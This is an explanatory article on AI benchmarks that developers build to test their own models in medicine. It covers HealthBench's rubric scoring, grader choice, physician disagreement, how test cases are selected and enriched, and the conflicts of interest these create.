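# Benchmarks that AI developers build to test their own models in medicine and other expert fields

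## What developer-built benchmarks are and how they are scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method for scoring the answers, so that people can compare AI models. A developer-built benchmark comes from a company that tests its own models on it, usually alongside its competitors' models. The best-known one in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in May 2025. It consists of conversations about health. For each conversation, doctors listed what a good reply should or should not contain, and a language model checks every reply against the list.

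OpenAI later published HealthBench Professional, which covers questions clinicians ask at work; MentalHealthBench; and GDPval, which covers tasks from many occupations outside medicine. Other companies have built similar tests. In medicine, these tests replaced older exam-style tests, and the reasons for the change explain most of the newer tests' unusual features.

### Questions without an answer key

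For years the standard way to test a model's medical knowledge was to give it a medical exam. MedMCQA, for example, contains more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian entrance exams. A program scores such a test by comparing the model's answer to each question with the one correct letter, so anyone who runs the program gets the same result. Because scoring requires no judgment once the answer key exists, it matters fairly little who built the test.

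Models then began to answer nearly every exam question correctly. Ethan Goh, who runs an AI evaluation group at Stanford, called the exam tests saturated, with models close to 100 per cent, in a post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Scores that high no longer show which models are better. On a 1,000-question exam, chance alone moves a score of 96 per cent by about 0.6 of a point in either direction, and a handful of badly written questions could account for much of any remaining difference between models. The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, audited medical benchmarks for a new index. It reran three tests of medical knowledge and dropped all three because the three best models on each test scored at least 85 out of 100.

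A high exam score also did not show how a model would behave with a patient. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe DR. INFO, an assistant for doctors that their company, Synduct, sells. It scored 95.4 per cent on questions from the American licensing exam, but the company suspected that the exam would miss practical failings and looked for a harder test. In one of the HealthBench conversations they reproduce, the user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give any further information. Multiple choice does not suit this exchange, because a good reply might decline to diagnose, name the more common causes, say which symptoms would make the headache urgent, or do several of these in any order and wording.

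Two excellent medical replies may share hardly a sentence, so resemblance to a doctor's model answer is a poor measure of a reply's quality. Doctors also differ about what excellent means. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts that physicians had given for OpenAI, each on one reply and one requirement. At least two physicians judged each pair, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. That rate is high given that physicians had already reached a consensus on the 34 requirements involved.

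Little of this disagreement comes from a few eccentric doctors. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts and differences between requirements for 15.8 per cent, while neither explained the remaining 81.8 per cent. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 of a percentage point. Doctors disagree most about middling replies and mostly agree about the clearly good and the clearly bad. Disagreement also occurs elsewhere in medicine. In a study they cite, pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed about 75 per cent of the time. Some answer keys are therefore missing because nobody has written them, but for a fair share of the questions the experts don't agree on an answer.

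A rubric is the list of criteria for one test case. Each criterion is a statement that a reply either meets or does not meet, with points attached, and the model that decides whether a reply meets each one is called the model grader. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) distinguish this method from two other ways of grading with a model. In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two replies and picks the better one, and the order in which they appear can affect its choice. In direct assessment, the grader gives a single reply a mark on a numerical scale, and one grader may give a 7 where another would give a 5. A rubric replaces both with a series of small yes-or-no questions, and readers can check which of them a reply failed.

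With a rubric, the doctor decides what matters in an answer once, when writing the criteria. The grader can then apply those criteria to any number of models, which makes the test inexpensive to repeat. Whoever organises the writing of the criteria therefore decides much of what counts as a good answer before any model is tested.

### HealthBench at its launch

OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries and who together covered 26 specialties and 49 languages. The resulting benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Fierce Healthcare reports that some conversations were generated synthetically and others came from people deliberately trying to make models fail, and that OpenAI selected them for difficulty. Some conversations are a single message, while others run over several turns and end with a user message that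 the model under test has to answer.

Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a reimplementation in a public library that the UK's AI Security Institute maintains, lists the share of conversations in each theme. The three largest are adapting advice to local health systems (22 per cent), answering under uncertainty (21 per cent) and suiting the language to a lay or professional reader (18 per cent). The others are asking for missing information (12 per cent), emergency referrals (just under 10 per cent), health data tasks such as drafting clinical notes (just under 10 per cent) and judging how much detail to give (7 per cent).

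The criteria carry labels as well, for the quality they examine:

| Quality | Share of criteria |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 33% |
| Context awareness | 16% |
| Communication quality | 8% |
| Following instructions | 4% |

OpenAI released two smaller sets along with the full HealthBench. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only the 34 criteria mentioned above. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that models at the time handled especially badly.

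The grader was GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models. It assessed each criterion separately, using the conversation and the reply to judge whether the reply met it. It was not shown how many points the criterion was worth, as Pombal and colleagues note, so a large penalty could not make it more lenient. OpenAI reported that the grader agreed with doctors about as much as doctors agreed with each other.

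OpenAI's o3 came first at launch, with 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, xAI's Grok 3 followed with 0.54 and Google's Gemini 2.5 with 0.52. OpenAI's older o1 scored 0.42, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.35, GPT-4o 0.32 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.16. On the Hard set, o3 scored 0.32. OpenAI also announced that its models already outperformed experts at writing such replies, and the trade press repeated the claim, for instance in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

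HealthBench was meant to keep separating models after exams no longer could, but it lost most of its ability to do so in about eighteen months. The seven scores above have a standard deviation of about 15 points on a 100-point scale. When InclusionMed ran HealthBench again in late 2026 on eight models, ranging from OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra to small open ones, the standard deviation was 4 points or less. The collaboration therefore dropped HealthBench from its index but kept HealthBench Professional.

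### From verdicts to a score

The scoring rule is short. Every criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and never zero. A negative criterion describes something a reply ought not to do, so "met" is bad news there. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a paper that uses HealthBench to check its own models, writes the rule out in full. For conversation *i*, with points *w* for each criterion and *z* equal to 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, the score is

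$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

A reply's score is the sum of the points for all the criteria it meets, including penalties, divided by the total positive points available. The benchmark score is the plain average of these scores over all conversations, with any average outside the range from 0 to 1 replaced by the nearer endpoint, a step called clipping.

An invented case shows how it works. A user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. The rubric has four criteria:

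| Criterion | Points | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen together with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +10 | met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +7 | not met |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about a safer painkiller | +5 | met |
| Tells the user to stop taking warfarin for a few days | −8 | met |

The reply earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of a possible 10 + 7 + 5 = 22, so it scores 7/22, or 0.32. Now suppose the grader overlooks the advice about stopping warfarin, the most dangerous part of the reply, perhaps because it is in a subordinate clause near the end. The reply then earns 15 points and scores 15/22, or 0.68, more than double the correct score.

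In a benchmark of 5,000 conversations, a single grading error of this size moves the average by only 0.007 points out of 100. Errors also do little to change a ranking if they affect all models equally or raise scores about as often as they lower them. Errors that mostly favor or penalize one model matter more. If a grader overlooked a penalty like this one in every tenth conversation, but only for one model, that model's score would rise by 3.6 points. At launch, two points separated Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5, and six separated o3 and Grok 3.

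A reply earns no points for avoiding a penalty, since the −8 is not part of the denominator. A penalty lowers the score more in a case with fewer positive points. The −8 takes 0.36 off the score in the warfarin case, but would take off 0.80 in a case with only ten positive points. Because every conversation counts equally in the average, a criterion's influence depends as much on the total positive points in its case as on the points the doctor gave it.

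Rubrics can also count one failing twice. Ravichandran and colleagues give the example of a conversation about a patient with haemophilia, a bleeding disorder, whose blood pressure keeps dropping. One criterion adds 10 points if the reply tells the user in the first sentence or two to call for help, and another deducts 10 if it fails to direct the user to emergency help. DR. INFO's reply left this out, so it lost 20 points that a single sentence at the top would have secured. It earned 7 points for mentioning fluids but missed another 8 because it gave no dose. Its total was −3 out of 25, a score of −0.12.

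Implementations differ on when to clip negative scores to zero. Inspect Evals leaves single conversations negative and clips only the final average, as the formula above does, and InclusionMed does the same for HealthBench Professional. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues clips each reply's score before averaging. For the haemophilia reply at −0.12 and the warfarin reply at 0.32, averaging first gives 0.10, while clipping first turns the −0.12 into 0 and gives 0.16. Clipping first raises the final score most on tests where many replies score below zero, such as HealthBench Hard.

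This may matter for Synduct's headline comparison, in which DR. INFO scores 0.68 on HealthBench Hard and GPT-5 scores 0.46. The GPT-5 figure comes from OpenAI, so if Synduct's code follows its pseudocode, the two scores were calculated differently. The effect is probably small for an average as high as DR. INFO's, but confirming that would require the scores for individual conversations.

The choice of grader affects scores more visibly. Inspect Evals uses the cheaper GPT-4o-mini by default, and its scores differ from those published at HealthBench's launch. On a sample of 250 Hard conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, compared with 0.02 at launch, and o1 scored 0.18, compared with 0.08. On 250 conversations from the full set, o3 scored 0.505, compared with 0.60. Standard errors were near 0.02, so sampling explains a little of the difference, but not a rise from 0.02 to 0.205. HealthBench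 scores therefore need to be reported with the name of the grader.

### The builder's conflict of interest

A party has a conflict of interest when it judges a question and would gain from one of the possible answers. This doesn't imply dishonesty. A referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has a conflict of interest even if she referees fairly.

For HealthBench, OpenAI organised the conversations, recruited the doctors, decided which cases to keep, supplied the grader and entered its own models, which it also sells. The commercial link became closer in April 2026, when OpenAI released HealthBench Professional alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product for the same group whose questions the benchmark contains, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. *MDIA* (2026), a paper about a diagnostic system that was itself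 tested on HealthBench Professional, warns that conflicts may arise when a benchmark's provider also sells models, and treats the scores as technical evidence that cannot replace clinical trials.

It is hard to say how this conflict of interest affects a score, because it can do so in very different ways, and a safeguard against one may be useless against another.

A developer could deliberately tilt a benchmark by wording the criteria to fit its own model's habits or by quietly dropping cases that rivals win. This would be risky with HealthBench, since anyone can read all 48,562 criteria and rerun the test with another grader. It would also probably require several colleagues to stay silent. Deliberate tilting is the least plausible way for a developer to favor its own model in an open benchmark, though it is more plausible when the benchmark is private.

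Even a careful developer can build a benchmark that favours its own models without intending to. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. To select hard cases, the team had doctors mark replies from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then removed cases with combined scores above 50 per cent. This sensible filter removes cases that those three models handle well, but not cases that only a Qwen model handles well. The team then tested two Qwen models against successors of the three. Whether the filter gave Qwen any advantage is unknown, and it could easily have given none. A reader who looked only at the criteria would not see such a bias. Choices of this kind can also hurt the builder, for instance if it selects cases that its own model fails.

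Selective publication happens after a test is built. A company can build several benchmarks and publish only those on which its model does well, or report a model's scores on some tests and omit others. Every published score may still be sound. If two equally good models each have an independent 50 per cent chance of winning any new benchmark, a company that builds five has a 31 in 32 chance, about 97 per cent, of finding at least one that its own model wins. Releasing the data from the published benchmark does not solve this problem, because the evidence is in the tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

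OpenAI's record on reporting results openly is mixed. The scoring code for HealthBench is in *simple-evals*, a collection that the company says it made public to be transparent about the accuracy figures it publishes. The results table there keeps several older tests "for completeness", even though OpenAI considers them saturated for its newer models, which is the opposite of selective reporting. Since July 2025, however, OpenAI has added no results for new models to the collection, and it chooses when and where to announce later scores.

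People who use or study a benchmark can have something to gain too. Synduct did not design HealthBench, but it ran the test on its own product and announced a win. Pombal and colleagues, who looked for bias in model graders on HealthBench, include two researchers at Sword Health, which develops its own mental health models and a benchmark for them. These interests don't make the findings wrong, and a reader who discounts every interested party will have few authors left in this field. It is more useful to ask what each party has let others check.

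### Why developers build them all the same

The simplest argument for having developers build these benchmarks is that they can pay for them. A rubric benchmark takes a lot of expert time. Zheng and colleagues needed 141 physicians to construct their 2,500 cases, with a second physician reviewing each one, and another 135 to write and score reference replies. HealthBench took 262 physicians. Academic studies of open-ended medical answers have often used small panels because of the cost. So far companies have been paying for work on this scale, though a public body could conceivably fund it every year or two, which is about how often the tests seem to need replacing.

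Developers can also see what people ask their models, and OpenAI measures its models on ChatGPT traffic. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, it estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65 per cent. A university could not have produced this estimate and cannot check it, because both the traffic and the definition of an unsatisfactory reply belong to OpenAI. The argument that developers can base benchmarks on real use is weaker for HealthBench, because its conversations came from synthetic generation and adversarial testing. It fits HealthBench Professional better. According to the abstract of *HealthBench Professional*, physicians wrote those conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, around tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work.

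Developers also need benchmarks to improve their own models. Pombal writes in *Inside MindEval* that Sword Health built one because it could not improve what it could not measure. A company that wants to find its own model's faults has good reason to make the test hard, but the test may not be as good at finding faults in other companies' models, which the company knows less well.

The strongest argument for developer-built benchmarks is that some are openly released. Much of what critics know about HealthBench comes from material OpenAI published: the conversations, the criteria, the scoring code under a permissive licence and, most usefully, its physicians' individual verdicts. Those verdicts let two authors analyse the physicians' disagreements without recruiting any doctors. Others have built on the same files. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) extracts the mental health conversations, adds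 a review by clinicians and uses graders from several vendors. Nigam Shah of Stanford Health Care told Fierce Healthcare at the launch that his group would add the data to its own benchmark, MedHELM.

That is not the norm in medicine. Of the 388 medical benchmarks that InclusionMed collected from all kinds of builders, only 104 came with enough material for someone else to reproduce the results directly, and 93 had no public material for this. An academic benchmark that nobody can rerun may deserve less trust than HealthBench, even if it has no conflict of interest.

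The main medical benchmarks from companies that build their own models differ widely in who does the grading and what outsiders can obtain. MindEval differs most from HealthBench. One model plays a patient with a backstory, the model being tested plays the clinician, and a third model grades the whole conversation on general criteria.

| Benchmark | Builder and date | Field | Criteria | Grader | Released |
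|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | OpenAI, May 2025 | General health, lay and professional | Physicians, for each case | GPT-4.1 | Conversations, criteria, physicians' verdicts, code |
| *MINDEVAL* | Sword Health, November 2025 | Mental health support | Five general criteria, each marked from 1 to 6 | A language model | Code |
| ClinConsensus | Alibaba, March 2026 | Chinese clinical practice | Physicians, 30 for each case | GPT-5.1, with a trained Qwen3-8B as second grader | Prompts and model settings |
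| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI, April 2026 | Clinicians' own work | Three or more physicians for each case | GPT-5.4 | 525 cases, criteria, scoring procedure |

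## How the test cases are chosen

Before anyone writes the grading criteria, the builder of a rubric benchmark has to find conversations, discard most of them and decide how many hard ones to keep. Each of these decisions can change which model scores highest. The most visible is a preference for cases that the builder's own models fail, which puts the builder at a disadvantage at first but gives it an advantage later.

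### Where the conversations come from

Most of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations are synthetic. In *Dissecting HealthBench*, Liu and Liu (2025) used text-analysis software to extract the diseases, symptoms and drugs mentioned in all 5,000. They found that 85 per cent of the conversations are in English and that a quarter contain 18 words or fewer. Hypersensitivity, which covers allergic reactions, is the most frequently mentioned condition (162 mentions), followed by dehydration (104). Postpartum depression (74) is mentioned more often than high blood pressure (68).

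This mix does not match how common the diseases are. Liu and Liu consider this a strength of HealthBench because they think the mix reflects what worries the public. That seems generous for synthetic data, because the mix of generated messages depends on the instructions used to produce them. It matches patients' worries only as far as the people who wrote those instructions knew them.

Experts can also write the cases themselves. Zheng and colleagues explain that for ClinConsensus, Alibaba's benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, physicians either invented scenarios from experience or anonymised real cases and rewrote them as short narratives. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI science benchmark that experts also wrote. Forty-two former olympiad medallists and team coaches wrote short-answer problems in physics, chemistry and biology, and 45 scientists wrote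 research problems meant to take a person at least three to five hours. Cases like these may be tidier than real life, but they have no built-in connection with any company's model.

Physicians held the conversations in HealthBench Professional with OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. People tend to use a tool for jobs they have found it can do, so the cases may lean towards work that suits ChatGPT. *InclusionMed* describes the task as writing the next reply in a conversation of one or more turns. Where there are several turns, the earlier replies presumably came from an OpenAI model, so a rival model has to continue a conversation in which the doctor's latest question responds to the OpenAI model's wording. The effect may well be small, and comparing the models on the single-message cases alone would give a rough idea of it.

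Test cases taken from a chat product also cover only work that people do by chat. HealthBench Professional has no cases in which the model works inside a hospital's patient records. PhysicianBench, which is also in the InclusionMed index, has 100 such cases. In each, the model has to find information in a simulated record system, carry out the actions a physician asks for and document them.

### From 15,079 candidates to 525

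OpenMFM, which publishes educational material for clinicians, reviewed *HealthBench Professional*, a paper by Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues at OpenAI. According to the review, OpenAI selected 525 test cases from 15,079 candidates. The project drew on 190 physicians in 50 countries. For each case, one physician held the conversation, wrote the rubric and gave a rating from 1 to 7. Another physician then checked the case for realism, difficulty and the quality of its rubric, and a final adjudication resolved any remaining ambiguity. About half of the selected cases ask for help with a diagnosis or treatment. Slightly more than a quarter involve writing and documentation, and most of the rest are research questions.

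Some candidate cases came from physicians doing their ordinary work in good faith. Others came from red teaming, in which physicians deliberately tried to make the model fail, and these make up about a third of the final set. OpenAI then used stratified sampling, dividing the pool into groups and drawing a chosen number of cases from each. It deliberately over-represented difficult cases, a practice called enrichment, so their share of the final set was about 3.5 times their share of the pool.

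Developers have a good practical reason not to draw test cases at random. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6 per cent of the replies safe and accurate, according to an OpenAI researcher cited by The Decoder. At that rate, 525 conversations drawn at random would contain about two bad replies, far too few to compare models on. Grading with a rubric is stricter than rating a reply "safe and accurate", but random sampling would cause a similar problem.

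Adding harder cases to a benchmark lowers the scores, so they are a poor guide to how often a model fails in practice. ChatGPT for Clinicians averaged 69 out of 100 on typical good-faith cases and 59 on the whole benchmark.

In *HealthBench Professional*, "difficult" meant difficult for OpenAI's frontier models. OpenMFM's review lists this among the limitations, since it may partly confound comparisons with other models. The review does not estimate the direction or size of the effect.

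OpenAI tested draft problems for its FrontierScience benchmark on its internal models. Writers had to change any olympiad problem that a model solved, and heavily rework or drop any research problem on which a model scored highly. Wang and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers behind the benchmark, therefore expect it to be biased against those models relative to others.

### Why selecting on one's own failures lowers one's own score

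An invented example shows where this bias comes from. Models A and B both average 60 on a large pool of cases. A's developer marks the 20 per cent of cases that A handles worst. On these, A averages 30 and B averages 45. B scores below its usual average because some of these cases are hard for any model, but it beats A because others are hard only for A. Since the overall averages are equal, A must be slightly better than B on the remaining cases. The developer then builds a test in which the marked cases make up 70 per cent, 3.5 times their share of the pool.

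| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases hard for A (20% of the pool) | 30 | 45 |
| All other cases (80% of the pool) | 67.5 | 63.75 |
| Average over the pool | 60 | 60 |
| Average over the test (70% hard for A) | 41 | 51 |

Two equally good models now appear to be almost ten points apart, and the developer's own model is behind. If *h* is the share of the test that consists of cases hard for A, B's lead in points is

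$$15h - 3.75(1-h) = 18.75h - 3.75$$

The lead is zero when *h* is 0.2, as in the pool, and grows by nearly two points for each further increase of 0.1. There would be no lead if the marked cases were equally hard for both models. The size of the bias therefore depends on how much the two models' weaknesses differ, which the developer cannot know without running B on the pool.

Readers can undo enrichment by stratified sampling if they know each group's average score and its share of the pool. Weighting the averages by those shares returns both models in the example to 60. This does not work for FrontierScience or ClinConsensus, because their builders removed easy cases altogether. It only partly works for HealthBench Professional, because red teaming shaped the pool itself. The doctors were looking for weaknesses in ChatGPT, and a team probing Claude would have found a different set.

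OpenAI's models have nevertheless come first on several tests that used their failures to choose cases. GPT-5.2 scored 77 per cent on FrontierScience's olympiad problems, compared with 76 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On HealthBench Professional at launch, GPT-5.4 scored about a point higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, even when tested outside the product for clinicians. GPT-5 was one of the three models used in the ClinConsensus filter, and GPT-5.2 still scored highest of the eleven models tested on that benchmark.

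This kind of selection cannot explain these leads and may have made them look smaller. OpenAI's models may be further ahead than the scores suggest, or another part of the design may have raised their scores. The ClinConsensus results don't show which is true because, although Alibaba had no reason to favour OpenAI, its main grader was OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

### Experiments on filtered test sets

The most thorough experiments on this question are older and come from outside medicine. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 language models and four sets of questions about reading and common sense. They chose one model as the "adversary" and trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions, each on a random portion of the data. They discarded the questions that most of these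 classifiers got right, and repeated this until few such questions remained. Then they tested all 18 models on the remaining questions. They repeated the whole procedure with each of the other models as adversary.

The filtered tests were harder. On one set, in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45 per cent. Guessing would score about 33 per cent.

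Filtering the test with a particular model, the adversary, usually put that model at the greatest disadvantage. Adversaries dropped several places in the ranking, except for the weakest models, which were already near the bottom, and none rose. The copy that filtered the test and the copy that took it shared only their initial training, so weaknesses can carry over between models built on the same base. The rest of the ranking also became unreliable, because all the models' scores were squeezed into a range of about ten points, where a handful of questions could change their order.

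Filtering also favoured questions on which people disagree. In two of the data sets, five people had labelled each question, and they agreed less often on the questions that remained, especially when the adversary was strong. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

A case on which every strong model scores badly may be hard, or its rubric may reflect one doctor's minority opinion. The second possibility is a particular worry in medicine, because physicians often disagreed in their HealthBench verdicts. The extra reviews for HealthBench Professional should catch some of these rubrics. For ClinConsensus, senior clinicians audited about a fifth of the cases left after filtering, and the team revised or removed those that failed the audit.

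Red teaming is closer to another method in the same study, in which people write questions to fool a particular model. In one such data set, the targeted model scored well below chance on the questions written to fool it. Phang and colleagues had only two such data sets and drew no strong conclusion.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to HealthBench Professional, because the models were tiny by today's standards, the questions had single correct answers, and the filter removed easy questions that OpenAI's sampling would have kept in smaller numbers. The size of the penalty could be quite different, but its direction is probably the same, since the arithmetic in the example above applies to any kind of model.

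Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several models at once, as ClinConsensus did, so that the whole penalty doesn't fall on one model. They did not test this, and they warn that it would not solve the problem of contested questions, which appeared whichever model did the filtering.

### Why the builder's next model seems to improve

A model's successor can easily look better on a test made of that model's failures. Part of the apparent improvement can be luck. Suppose a model answers one question in five badly, at random, so that no question is harder for it than any other. Its developer asks 1,000 questions, collects the 200 or so failures and calls them a hard test. If the model is asked the same 200 questions again, it will answer about 160 of them well. Its score will have risen from 0 to about 80 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. This is an example of regression to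 the mean, in which a result picked for being extreme is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

A developer can remove this element by scoring the old model on fresh replies instead of the replies used to select the cases. OpenAI appears to do this for HealthBench Professional, since its main comparisons average eight samples per case.

Collecting fresh replies from the old model does not remove its lasting weaknesses, though, and the next model may not share them. Suppose model A's successor also averages 60 on the pool but has different weaknesses, and scores 45 on the cases that were hard for A, as B did. On the enriched test it scores 51 where A scored 41, so the developer can report a gain of more than nine points although the new model is no better over the whole pool. B's successor would not get this artificial gain, because the developer did not choose the cases for B's failures.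 The gain is smaller if A's successor inherits some of A's weaknesses, as the experiments with shared base models suggest it will.

HealthBench Hard shows the expected pattern but only weakly supports the explanation for it. According to a chart by OpenAI, o3 scored 59.8 on the full HealthBench and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 67.2, a gain of 7.4 points. On the Hard set, the score rose from 31.6 to 46.2, a gain of 14.6 points. The gain on the Hard set was about twice as large, mostly because o3 started from a lower score there. GPT-5 recovered 18 per cent of the points that o3 had missed on the full benchmark and 21 per cent of those it had missed on the Hard set.

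Comparing how OpenAI's newer models and their rivals handle the hard cases is more informative. *HealthBench-Psych* tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations, 119 of which also belong to HealthBench Hard. Scores on those 119 were lower than on all 610 by 22 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 20 for its GPT-5.6 Sol, about 20 for Claude Opus 5 and 22 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. With so few conversations, each Hard score is uncertain by about five points in either direction, but the results show no sign of a lasting advantage or disadvantage for OpenAI. HealthBench Hard may mostly contain cases that are hard for every model, in which case the way they were selected did little harm. Selection could have a larger effect in HealthBench Professional, which used red teaming and ratings of OpenAI's models.

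### What an average over the mix hides

The choice of test cases also determines which medical problems affect a benchmark's score, and by how much. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (*BMJ Mental Health*, 2026) analyzes this in HealthBench, where it identified 332 mental health conversations. The shares below come from that analysis, and the numbers of conversations are calculated from those shares.

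| Topic | Share of mental health conversations | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 26.8% | 89 |
| Suicidal crisis | 4.5% | 15 |
| Eating disorders | 1.5% | 5 |
| Psychosis | 0.9% | 3 |

If a model scored 60 on every topic and its replies to people in suicidal crisis then became so bad that they scored 0, its mental health average would fall by 2.7 points and its overall HealthBench score by less than 0.2 of a point. A ten-point improvement on postpartum depression would almost exactly offset the drop in the mental health average. A fall from 60 to 0 on psychosis would lower the mental health average by about half a point and barely change the overall score.

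In the analysis, mental health scores were also compared with overall scores on a sample of 500 conversations. Each system's mental health score was between 3.4 points below and 4.7 points above its overall score. These differences are about as large as the gaps between leading models when HealthBench came out, so a hospital that used overall scores to choose a model for psychiatric patients could pick the wrong one. The mental health score would be a better guide, but it is also an average, and postpartum depression makes up the largest part of it.

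None of HealthBench's seven themes is a medical specialty, so counting the mental health conversations takes some work. *HealthBench-Psych* found 610, while the BMJ analysis found 332. For the higher count, a language model screened the corpus, and three clinicians reviewed the candidates without seeing the model's labels. Their broad definition included sleep problems, substance use and dementia. The overall picture is still similar. Mental health around pregnancy and birth is the largest category, with 112 conversations, while suicidality and self-harm together have 19.

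The BMJ analysis proposes reporting benchmark results for each clinical domain. A developer that already runs HealthBench could do this with almost no extra work by filtering its existing results with the list of conversation identifiers in *HealthBench-Psych*.

Separate scores would still be very imprecise for the rarest topics. A leading model's average over the 610 conversations is uncertain by about two points either way. If scores vary as much within each topic as they do overall, the uncertainty is about 12 points for 19 conversations and about 30 for the three on psychosis. Making those scores useful would require collecting or writing more conversations on these topics.

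## Who writes the scoring criteria and what they reward

In medical benchmarks, physicians usually write down what a good reply to each case contains, after the developer has chosen the cases. The physicians decide a great deal, but the company picks them, sets the format of the criteria and decides how the points add up. Because the company's choices apply to every case, they have a wider effect than one physician's quirks, which affect only a few.

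### From recruitment to a finished rubric

OpenAI recruited the physicians for both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, so it determined their mix of countries and specialties. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, a language model generated HealthBench's synthetic conversations from material that physicians had listed. Filters then removed irrelevant, unrealistic or inconsistent conversations before physicians wrote the criteria.

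The developer also chooses the form of the criteria, and there is a good reason for HealthBench's yes-or-no format. Google Research compared yes-or-no criteria with Likert scales, where raters choose a score from a short numerical range, and found that raters agreed with each other significantly more on the yes-or-no version. An adaptive version kept the high agreement and cut evaluation time by more than half. However, the format probably favours qualities that fit into a short statement. Checking whether a reply gives the maximum dose of a drug is much easier than checking whether its explanation would make sense to a frightened patient.

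Physicians have the most freedom when they draft the criteria, but a company can steer them even then. Canvas Medical, which sells software for patient records, tests a tool called Hyperscribe that turns recorded consultations into chart entries. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for it, according to *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026). The clinicians could start from an empty or pre-filled rubric and had full authority over the final wording, but every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one against repeating what the chart already contained. The median rubric had five criteria, so the company set the subject of about two in five.

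In HealthBench, physicians assign points to each criterion, while OpenAI sets the range of points and the rule for combining them. That rule is compensatory, so points for one good feature can make up for a serious fault elsewhere. In the invented warfarin case above, a reply that told the user to stop taking the blood thinner still scored 0.32. Zheng and colleagues chose a stricter rule for ClinConsensus, which requires a reply to cover enough of the criteria together to reach a threshold. Another benchmark, GAPS, fails a reply for any catastrophic error, however many points it earned elsewhere. Three companies could use the same physicians' criteria and the same grader but publish quite different scores because their scoring rules differ.

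The last step is reviewing the criteria, which physicians also do for HealthBench Professional. Canvas Medical uses a mechanical check instead. Before writing a rubric, a clinician picks the best and worst of several notes. The scoring model then grades both notes three times with the rubric, and the company accepts the rubric only if the best note's lowest score is above the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Some failures may come from errors by the scoring model, but the pass rate suggests that experts often struggle to turn their preferences into criteria a machine can apply.

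### What physicians' disagreement implies

In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, differences between physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. This is still the best evidence on how much verdicts depend on the individual physician.

The 81.8 per cent that neither physicians nor criteria explained is what the statistical model left over, so it cannot be read simply as the effect of the case. It includes how well a particular reply fits a particular criterion, how a particular doctor reacts to that combination, and plain inconsistency. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can separate these sources. Inconsistency could be a large part of it. In a pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53 per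 cent of the time.

The developer can partly control one cause of disagreement, which is missing or ambiguous information in the conversation. Physicians disagreed on 28 per cent of cases with such gaps and 13 per cent of cases without them. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller conversations might therefore reduce disagreement a little, although these gaps explain only about 3 per cent of it. They would also leave less opportunity to test whether a model asks for missing information, to which HealthBench devotes a whole theme. Criteria on that behaviour have the highest rate of disagreement, 30 per cent.

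Judging by these figures, replacing some of the physicians who gave the verdicts would probably change little. The figures are weaker evidence about the physicians who write criteria, because everyone in this data set was applying one of 34 existing criteria, and two doctors who grade equally strictly can still disagree widely about what belongs in a rubric.

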